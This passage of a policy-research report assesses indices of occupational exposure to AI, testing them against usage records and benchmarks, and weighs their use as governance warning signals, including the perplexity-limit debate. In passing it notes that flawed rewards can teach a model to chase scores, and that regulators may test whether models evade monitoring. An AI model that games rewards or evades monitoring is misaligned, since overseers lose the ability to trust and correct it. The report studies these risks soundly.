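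Some studies find more agreement between models. The three models that Dominski and colleagues used ranked occupations very similarly, perhaps because each rated small subtasks on a numerical scale instead of sorting whole tasks into four classes. In Schaal's study, ratings from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had a correlation of 0.81, but those from Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of only 0.60 with OpenAI's. Gemini rated pharmacy, library and forest technicians as far more exposed than the other models did, apparently because of the word "technician".

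The rubric for Schaal's index covers features of the task, such as how much digital data exists about it and how much of the skill is hard to put into words, rather than what current AI can do. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Schaal takes this as support for using language models as raters, but the scores may reflect the models' general impression of which jobs are cerebral, whatever the rubric covers.

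A patent-text index avoids this problem because the same program applied to the same patents always gives the same scores, but those scores can still measure the wrong thing.

### Agreement with observed use

Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure in 2026, based on records of how people use Claude. It combines the usage records with O\*NET's tasks and the β ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores zero unless it has at least 100 recorded work-related uses and a β of at least 0.5. For tasks that meet both conditions:

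observed exposure of a task = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of its uses that automate the work

Suppose Claude's records contain 400 work-related uses of a task. In 60% of them, people handed the work to Claude, and in the rest they worked alongside it. The task scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. With only 90 uses, it would score zero. It would also score zero with 4,000 uses if GPT-4 had judged in 2023 that a language model couldn't halve the time the task takes.

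An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by estimated working time. Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, and 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero. According to the β ratings, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure covers only 33%.

Anthropic interprets the gap as room for use to grow. Its example is authorizing drug refills, which has the highest possible β but doesn't appear in Claude's usage records. Legal limits or missing software could explain the absence, but the rating could also be too generous, or pharmacies could be using another company's product.

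The usage records give some support to the β ratings. Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible account for 97% of Claude's recorded use, although only about 55% of all tasks have that rating. Anthropic calculated the 97% before applying the condition on β, so the condition can't have produced it. The result shows that the ratings exclude work that people don't bring to a chatbot well, such as most physical work.

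Testing the ratings against the finished measure is different because the measure already contains them. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, by Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows how much this overlap matters. The researchers had seven language models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, then checked how well the new ratings and the older β ratings identified the tasks with positive observed exposure.

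The test used 3,391 held-out tasks, of which 257 had positive observed exposure. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that an index gives a randomly chosen used task a higher score than a randomly chosen unused one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect index gives 1. The β ratings scored 0.766.

Most of that result follows from the way Anthropic built the measure. Of the 3,134 tasks without observed exposure, 1,528 had a β of zero. Every used task must have a β of at least 0.5, so it beats all 1,528 automatically. Among the tasks that the β ratings count as feasible, the AUC was only 0.543, close to guessing. Putting the two groups together gives:

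(1,528 × 1 + 1,606 × 0.543) ÷ 3,134 = 0.766

An index that correctly identified the tasks with a β of zero and rated all the others at random would score 0.744. The ratings of Eloundou and colleagues therefore do little to show which feasible tasks people use Claude for.

The newer ratings did better. In the versions that used no data from Anthropic, the average of the seven models scored about 0.65 among feasible tasks. Part of the newer ratings' advantage across all tasks came from their finer scale, since β has only three values. They also separated physical from non-physical tasks better, with an AUC of 0.885 to 0.915 compared with 0.815. That test used a classification by Microsoft researchers that doesn't depend on Claude.

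Some scores changed a lot between the older ratings and the version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match Claude usage. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. The patent index of Septiandri and colleagues, by contrast, had placed paralegals among its twenty lowest occupations.

### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

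The number of workers an index counts as exposed depends heavily on how much credit it gives to tasks that need more than a chatbot alone. The β score gives these tasks half credit. Mouchel and colleagues varied this credit from 0 to 1 and recalculated the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need more than a chatbot | Eloundou ratings, millions of workers | New ratings, millions of workers |
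|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The column of new ratings is for the version that uses news and research as context but no Claude data. With the Eloundou ratings, the count runs from about 4% of workers to 57%, although every task keeps the same rating throughout. The count is so sensitive because many occupations sit near the threshold, so a small change in the credit can move all their workers across it. For example, if a chatbot could halve the time for 30% of a job and additional software could do so for another 50%, the job scores 0.425 with a credit of 0.25 and 0.55 with a credit of 0.5.

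Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit unbuilt software deserves. That is true of a count for a single date, but over time researchers can observe which of these tasks AI systems come to handle without additional software. The new rubric assumes a system that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs. Six of the seven models gave more tasks full credit than GPT-4 had in 2023, and all seven put far fewer in the category for tasks that need something more. Some of that shift may reflect progress in AI, but the raters and the rubric changed at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much.

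### Who leaves the records

Records of chatbot use come from the people who use a particular product, and they differ from the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measured the difference with a simple ratio:

representation of an occupation = its share of conversations ÷ its share of employment

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer product but only 3.4% of US employment, a ratio of about 9. Food preparation occupations account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, a ratio of about 0.08. The share of computer and mathematical work is higher in Claude's business channel, at 52%.

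Yin and Ogut built ten versions of a score like Anthropic's, changing only the source of the usage data, and estimated how each version related to employment after 2022. The estimates varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching from Claude's consumer product to its business channel reversed the sign of the estimate. When they reweighted the usage data to match the workforce, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93% and the one based on Microsoft's Copilot by 42%.

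An index can match Claude's usage records partly because it ranks the occupations of Claude's customers highly. A patent index that ranked programmers low would score badly on such a test, and one that ranked plant operators high would get no credit for it, even if AI were widespread in control rooms. People also use different products for different tasks. Steele and Cruz found that people use ChatGPT at work more for making decisions and finding information, while teaching and advising are more prominent among Claude's uses. Comparing an index with usage records from several products would reduce this problem, though not for software built into equipment.

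A task can also have many recorded uses even if AI doesn't do it quickly or well. In the version adjusted to match Claude usage, Mouchel and colleagues gave the lowest rating to 304 of 1,288 tasks with observed exposure. Most of these tasks involve some writing or documentation that Claude can help with, but workers spend most of their time on other parts of the task.

### Agreement with tested performance

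Researchers can now check exposure estimates against what AI systems can do by giving the systems samples of professional work and grading the results. Equitable Growth argues that nobody can know whether current estimates are correct, because researchers can't yet compare them with evidence. That is fair for long-run effects on jobs but too pessimistic for capability.

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. The tasks come from people who do the work and require finished products such as a legal brief. The occupations consist mainly of knowledge work and are the ones with the largest total pay in nine major sectors of the US economy.

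The Remote Labor Index instead tests AI agents on real projects that people do remotely. Lund and colleagues report that the leading agents completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard when Mazeika and colleagues published the index in 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is best treated as a baseline for measuring progress.

A high exposure score is compatible with a low completion rate, because an agent that produces a usable draft might halve a designer's time on a project and still fail to finish it alone. Completion rates are therefore a suitable test for an index of replacement, but an index of time saved should be tested against measured savings. Patent-text indices aren't defined as measures of either, so it is hard to choose the right test for them.

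Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to cover the whole economy. They had one language model write realistic requests from workers and another check that the requests were plausible and answerable. They generated 50 requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations and had a further model judge the tested systems' answers. The results had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's. They estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

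The 0.67 supports the cheaper benchmark, but it appears to describe agreement about which AI systems are better within each occupation. An exposure index instead compares occupations by how good AI is at the tasks of each. A benchmark could rank ten systems correctly for both lawyers and accountants without showing whether law or accounting is easier for AI. The judge also scored each answer against one from a reference model, OpenAI's o3-mini, so a system could beat that model by a wide margin in law without doing legal work well.

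Wan and colleagues estimated exposure with a more detailed method than a rubric. A language model simulates a worker by breaking a task into steps, estimating how long each takes, and calculating how much time a chatbot would save. For a restaurant host who takes reservations, the rubric-based estimate was a saving of 80% to 100%. The simulation's estimate was 0% to 25%, because updating the waiting list and calling guests back would need software connected to the restaurant's systems.

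By this method, 46.6% of occupations could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of their tasks, compared with 68.7% under the rubric. The lower figure is more plausible for chatbots, since the method accounts for obstacles that a general rating tends to miss. But a language model still simulates the worker, and nobody timed real workers, such as restaurant hosts.

Wan and colleagues also compared their estimates with Claude's usage records. The simulation predicted savings of at least a quarter for 73% of the 2,017 tasks with significant use. However, 79% of the 7,159 tasks with predicted savings that large had little or no recorded use. They conclude that use lags behind potential, but the usage records could look the same if the simulation overestimated the savings.

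### What a direct test of a patent index would need

These performance tests cover judgement-based and simulated scores. Wan and colleagues didn't include a patent-text index in their comparisons, and in July 2026 Rai described the construct validity of Webb's patent score as untested. But the materials for a direct test exist. A researcher could build an index from patents published before a fixed date, such as the end of 2022, and then have a later AI system attempt tasks from many occupations. Each occupation's result would be the share of tasks on which expert graders found the system's work as good as a professional's. The researcher would then check whether occupations with higher patent scores had better results.

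GDPval alone is too small to test an index. With 44 occupations, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.55, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Narrowing the interval to about 0.20 to 0.40 would take around 320 occupations. Wan and colleagues estimate that reviewing GDPval's 1,320 tasks cost about $566,000, or $429 each. At that rate, reviewing 30 tasks for each of 320 occupations would cost about $4.1 million, not including the cost of grading AI systems' answers.

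Testing a small sample of tasks in each occupation would also lower the measured correlation. If a system succeeds on half of an occupation's tasks, a sample of 30 estimates its success rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With this sampling error, if true success rates have a standard deviation of 12 points across occupations, a true correlation of 0.50 between the patent score and performance would be measured as about 0.40.

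The choice of occupations matters just as much. GDPval's occupations are nearly all knowledge work, so they differ less from one another than occupations in general do, which lowers correlations. If the patent scores of the selected occupations varied only half as much as those of all occupations, a correlation of 0.50 across the whole economy would shrink to about 0.28 in the sample. The sample would also leave out plant operators and laboratory technicians, for whom the patent score might add information that the other indices lack. Testing AI on their work requires images, sensor readings and sometimes equipment, as the radiology benchmarks do for one profession.

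A fair test would also have to control for cognitive ability. The standard way to do this is a partial correlation, which measures the relationship between two things after removing what each shares with a third:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the index and AI performance, r₁₃ is the correlation between the index and cognitive ability, and r₂₃ is the correlation between performance and cognitive ability. Suppose r₂₃ is 0.60. An index like AIOE, with Rai's figure of 0.85 for r₁₃, might have a correlation of 0.55 with performance but a partial correlation of only 0.09. A patent index like Webb's, with 0.13 for r₁₃, might have a correlation of only 0.30 with performance but a partial correlation of 0.28. The patent index would then add more information despite its lower simple correlation with performance.

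Researchers should also run the test with scores built from patents unrelated to AI. If those scores predicted AI performance equally well, the index's apparent success would come from the technical vocabulary of certain jobs. Comparing tasks within the same occupation would be a stricter test, because differences in pay, education and general job content between occupations could not affect the result.

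Researchers could give the same tasks to successive generations of AI systems to find out when AI first did each one well. They could then check whether patents matching a task became more common before that date or only after it.

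## Using an index as a warning signal for AI governance

An exposure index good enough for research may not be good enough to trigger a government response. How accurate and early it must be depends on what the response is. If an alarm only leads an analyst to study an occupation more closely, a false alarm wastes a few days of work. If it stops a company from training a model, a false alarm could cost billions of dollars, and a missed one could cost more.

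### What governments rely on now

Exposure scores already help governments decide which workers may need support. In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects employment ten years ahead, released categories that rate each occupation's exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. It based them on five sets of scores by outside researchers. According to the trade publication TechInformed, three sets estimate what AI could do by comparing its capabilities with the tasks or abilities each occupation involves, and two draw on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

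The Bureau converts the scores to percentile ranks so that it can compare sources with different scales. It then takes medians, which limit the influence of one unusual source. If three sources put an occupation at the 60th, 65th and 95th percentiles, the median is 65 and the average is about 73. The Bureau also uses a clustering procedure to group similar occupations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) states that its categories do not estimate AI adoption, worker replacement or productivity, and that they rank occupations only relative to one another. It also notes that its three theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 at the latest. The first limit matters because occupations in the same category can have different employment projections. Customer service representatives and web developers are both among the 206 occupations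 rated very high, but the Bureau expects employment by 2035 to fall by 5% for customer service representatives, a loss of 141,800 jobs, and to grow by nearly 4% for web developers.

Before the Bureau of Labor Statistics had its own categories, it used the scores of Felten and colleagues, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations its staff should research for evidence. According to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff generally change a projection only where that evidence is convincing. This is a sensible use of an uncertain score, because a high score by itself only leads to more research.

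A government deciding which workers to support with money would need more than a measure of their exposure to AI. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Manning and colleagues, which found that workers in highly exposed occupations tend to have more savings and more transferable skills than others, so the most exposed workers are often not the most vulnerable. O\*NET also has no separate category for data workers, who label and sort the material that AI companies train on, so no index built on O\*NET could warn about them.

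Regulators rely mostly on AI companies to tell them what the companies are building. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law uses patent text as a trigger, and patent text is not among the Bureau's five inputs. Limits on how capable AI may become are still only proposals, and the companies proposing them want to base them on measurements of the models themselves.

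### Seven conditions

A text-based index would have to meet seven testable conditions before a government tied any of these decisions to it.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Link to capability | Score occupations from old patents or postings, then have later AI systems attempt their tasks |
| Lead time | Find out when AI first did each task well, and check how long before that the index rose |
| Known error rates | Choose an alarm level, then count missed and false alarms among cases that played no part in choosing it |
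| Coverage of private work | List advances that companies disclosed late, and check which of them had moved the index |
| Resistance to gaming | Ask patent lawyers and recruiters to reword documents without changing the substance, then recalculate |
| Repeatable versions | Have an outside group reproduce the scores from published data and code |
| An action tied to the alarm | Write down in advance who does what when the alarm goes off, then rehearse it |

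Nobody seems to have compared a patent-text index directly with graded AI performance, so these indices have not passed the first test. A regulator who used one to set a limit on AI systems would be relying on a link between the index and performance that researchers haven't shown. The Bureau needs much less evidence to use scores for choosing research topics, because staff check each occupation before anything changes.

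### How much warning is left after the delay

The warning that a patent gives is shorter than the time between the invention and the finished system:

usable warning = time from filing to a working system − time from filing to publication − time to calculate the index − time to act

Suppose a company files a patent application 30 months before its system can do the task. Publication takes 18 months, researchers need 3 months to update the index, and a ministry needs 12 months to set up a training program. The program then starts 33 months after the filing, three months after the system can do the task.

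The progress that AI makes during the publication delay can be estimated from a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's staff fit a curve to each system's successes and failures on tasks of known length, then read off where it crosses 50%. In its original data, METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace:

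number of doublings = 18 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.6

growth in time horizon = 2^2.6 ≈ 6

If the best systems could handle one-hour tasks when an inventor filed a patent, they would handle six-hour tasks by the time an outsider could read it.

The doubling time in this calculation is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation it tested. A 10% change either way would put the growth over 18 months between about 5-fold and 7-fold. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others.

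A sixfold increase in task length doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. All of the tasks are also software tasks, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at other work, such as reading medical scans.

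The seven-month doubling time may also be too long for 2026. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If the horizon's doubling time halved to three and a half months, the 18-month delay in patent publication would contain 5.1 doublings, or about 35-fold growth. That delay is fixed by law and custom, so patents give less warning the faster AI improves.

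Job postings avoid most of this delay because they are public from the day they appear. Vacancies at AI developers are the earliest signal in postings, and falling demand in exposed occupations is the last.

### Why most alarms could be false

Most warnings from a seemingly accurate index can be false if the event it detects is rare. Suppose that AI has crossed some threshold, such as doing half of an occupation's tasks to a professional standard, in 45 of 900 occupations. If an index catches 70% of those occupations and wrongly flags 20% of the others, it will flag about 32 occupations correctly and 171 wrongly.

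| | AI crossed the line | AI did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31.5 | 171 | 202.5 |
| No alarm | 13.5 | 684 | 697.5 |
| Total | 45 | 855 | 900 |

share of alarms that are right = 31.5 ÷ 202.5 ≈ 16%

About five of every six alarms are false, and the index still misses 13 or 14 of the occupations it should flag. For half the alarms to be correct, the index could wrongly flag only about 3.7% of the other occupations.

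The alarm could still help a government decide where to test, because a flagged occupation is about three times as likely to have crossed the line as one picked at random. Wan and colleagues estimated that expert review of GDPval costs $429 a task. At that rate, preparing 30 test tasks for each of 900 occupations would cost about $11.6 million. Preparing them only for the flagged occupations would cost $2.6 million and cover 70% of the occupations that have crossed the line. But the alarm would not justify telling workers in 171 occupations that AI is about to replace them.

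Requiring two indices to agree would reduce false alarms. If a second index had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, both would flag 22 of the 45 real cases and 34 of the other 855 occupations. That would make 39% of alarms right, but more than half of the real cases would be missed. The mistakes would probably be related, though. Two patent-text indices would share the technical vocabulary that makes some jobs resemble almost any patent, so the second would often repeat the first one's errors. A patent index and a postings index would make a better pair because they have less in common.

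The share of alarms that are false also falls as AI improves. If AI had crossed the line in 450 of the 900 occupations, 78% of the same index's alarms would be correct, even though the index itself had not improved. The alarms are therefore least reliable early on, when a warning would be most useful.

No existing patent-text index has known error rates, because nobody has a list of occupations in which AI has passed a defined threshold. Most of the indices also have no real alarm level, because they flag a fixed share of tasks or occupations no matter how good AI is. The Bureau's categories are also relative, so they would contain a "very high" group even in a year when AI made no progress.

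A government could at least publish the uncertainty in its index. Michelle Yin's team showed how much the scores depend on the language model that does the rating. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin recommends that researchers report the whole range of estimates. Yin also advises governments not to base retraining priorities on a single model's estimate.

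### Private work and gaming

Much of the AI work that matters most to regulators never appears in patents or job postings. In 2026, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for three internal models stronger than any the public had seen. According to 80,000 Hours, their best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research.

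Progress of that kind could even lower an index based on job postings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If agents take over more of this work, a company may advertise fewer research jobs while its research speeds up, and an outsider counting vacancies would wrongly conclude that it had slowed. CSET's company indicators would have the same problem even if they were still being updated.

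Access to a company's internal evidence has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development. Such a rule would cover far more of the relevant work than any index built on public text.

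Public text is also easy to manipulate. Companies now have little reason to consider an exposure index when they word a patent, but they would if a high score brought inspections. A company could describe a system for reviewing contracts as a method for ranking strings of text. It could also file only in the United States and ask the patent office not to publish the application before grant, or keep the invention secret. Under the closest-patent rule, rewording a single abstract could remove a task from the count. Job postings are even easier to manipulate, since an employer can write "software engineer" and explain the project at the interview.

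A start-up looking for investors might also raise an index's score by filling its patents with AI vocabulary, and a trade union might cite the higher score. Researchers would therefore learn little about how an index behaves as a trigger by validating it on data from before anyone used it as one. They can estimate the risk in advance by having lawyers reword a sample of abstracts, but they can't know how hard companies would try to change the score.

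### Versions and responses

Patent-text indices are the easiest to repeat, whereas a commercial language model used to rate tasks may be gone a year later. However, most of the published indices are one-off projects, and a warning signal has to come out on a schedule. Postings indices are easier to keep current but harder to repeat. Lightcast updates its data constantly, but it is a private company that sells the data, and it revises its list of AI skills every year.

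Lund and colleagues want exposure measures to have numbered versions, like software, with validation for each question people use them to answer. They show how the Eloundou scores have aged using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. GPT-4, the model behind the 2023 Eloundou scores, stood at 126 on that index. By the time Lund and colleagues wrote, the best models were about 26% higher, but analysts were still using the 2023 scores. The Bureau does better because it dates its categories, lists their limits and publishes the data, though the capabilities behind its theoretical inputs are just as old.

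Officials also need to agree beforehand on how they will respond to a signal. Otherwise, they will argue about whether the alarm is real when they need to act. Lund and colleagues recommend planning for several scenarios, each with a clear trigger. A labor ministry might decide, for instance, to survey employers within three months if an occupation's patent score and its share of postings with AI skills both double within two years. If the survey confirms a change in hiring, the ministry will open a retraining fund. The fund is the only expensive step, and it depends on the survey result rather than on patents.

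The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Takeoff Tracker is a partial step toward a warning signal. It follows 12 economic series for signs of explosive growth caused by AI and grades each by a fixed, published rule. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. But one of those two was the share of income that goes to capital instead of labor, which the lab describes as continuing a long-running upward trend. A series that was already rising before modern AI can be graded "strong" even if AI has no effect on it, so a fixed rule doesn't help much if the link to AI is weak. The tracker also doesn't commit anyone to a response.

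### The same conditions applied to perplexity

In late 2026, the heads of research at two leading AI companies publicly disagreed about a very different measure. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior.

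Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token:

loss = average over tokens of −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave the actual next tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.61) ÷ 2 = 1.15 and its perplexity about 3.2. That perplexity means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

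OpenAI calculates its models' loss, or log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models below 0.80 showed sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at around 0.76 they began to consistently solve long-standing open mathematical problems.

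Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be. As the basis for a limit, though, it has a serious gap. It describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward the model for solving problems. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

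| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

In this small group of models, a limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o1 and o3, which were more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

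Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how fast capability rises when perplexity stays the same. Among models that reason before answering, it rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the frontier gained 10 points a year, models under a perplexity cap would still gain about 5. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' models, which outsiders can't test in the same way. Still, the result suggests that a cap would slow AI progress by half at most.

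Perplexity gives much earlier warning than patents because a developer knows the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before it has finished the model and long before the public sees it. Perplexity also covers secret models, which no patent index can. But only the developer can calculate it, whereas anyone can check a patent score. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledged that companies use different test data and training mixtures. Competitors and regulators also can't simply download OpenAI's sample of company code.

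Pachocki also pointed out that the loss can't fall to zero, because some text is unpredictable, and that nobody knows where the floor is. Near the floor, a small drop in loss would correspond to a large jump in ability. Equal drops in loss would then represent unequal amounts of progress, much as Fithian found with time horizons. A regulator would have to set later thresholds closer together without knowing how close.

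Both sides worry about gaming. Kaplan invoked Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people are judged by it. A limit on loss alone would also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or behave in ways nobody intended. Shifting effort this way to stay under a limit may therefore make a model less safe, whereas rewording a patent only hides what a company is doing.

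California's SB 53 relies on a measure of inputs, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less. Lawmakers have to notice this before they can lower the threshold.

The perplexity proposal goes further than any text-based index in tying the alarm to an action. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30 statement, proposes that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the models. It doesn't give a number for that threshold. It also describes perplexity as a complement to other evaluations, so the two companies are closer than the headlines suggested.

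Kaplan would use benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), an independent commentator, likewise called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

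### One cheap source among several

If a measure taken directly from the models can't serve as the only trigger, an index computed from patents is even less suited to that role. The better argument for text-based indices is that they are cheap and can be calculated without a company's permission. METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic, and OpenAI says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. Patents and postings are incomplete, but a company can't redact them once they are published.

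They may also cover AI built into factory and laboratory equipment, which the Bureau's categories could easily miss because their inputs mostly concern language models.

Combining measures has worked in at least one case. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Frank, Ahn and Moro combined five exposure measures. No single measure predicted unemployment risk well, but together the five explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations. Because the study fitted the weights to unemployment data, the result is evidence about jobs. A combination that predicts AI's capabilities would need weights fitted to graded tests.

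The first argument against using an index as a warning signal is that direct measurement has become much easier. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. That is a reason to spend more on testing, and validating a patent index would draw on the same budgets. A few million dollars would pay for either the direct test of a patent index or tests of AI on the work of several hundred occupations, without an index.

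Some policies don't need a warning signal. Lund and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for measures that are worth having however AI develops, such as stronger worker protections, more technical expertise in government and systems for reporting harmful incidents. For worker support, Equitable Growth accepts that exposure scores can help governments decide where to direct aid until better data exist, but urges them to collect data on how AI is changing work.

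The greatest danger in relying on a text index is false reassurance. A flat patent series could mean that inventors have stopped working on a task, that they have moved to methods they keep secret, or that the last 18 months of applications are still unpublished. A regulator can reasonably respond to a sudden rise by questioning a company or commissioning a test, but it shouldn't cancel a test because the index hasn't risen.
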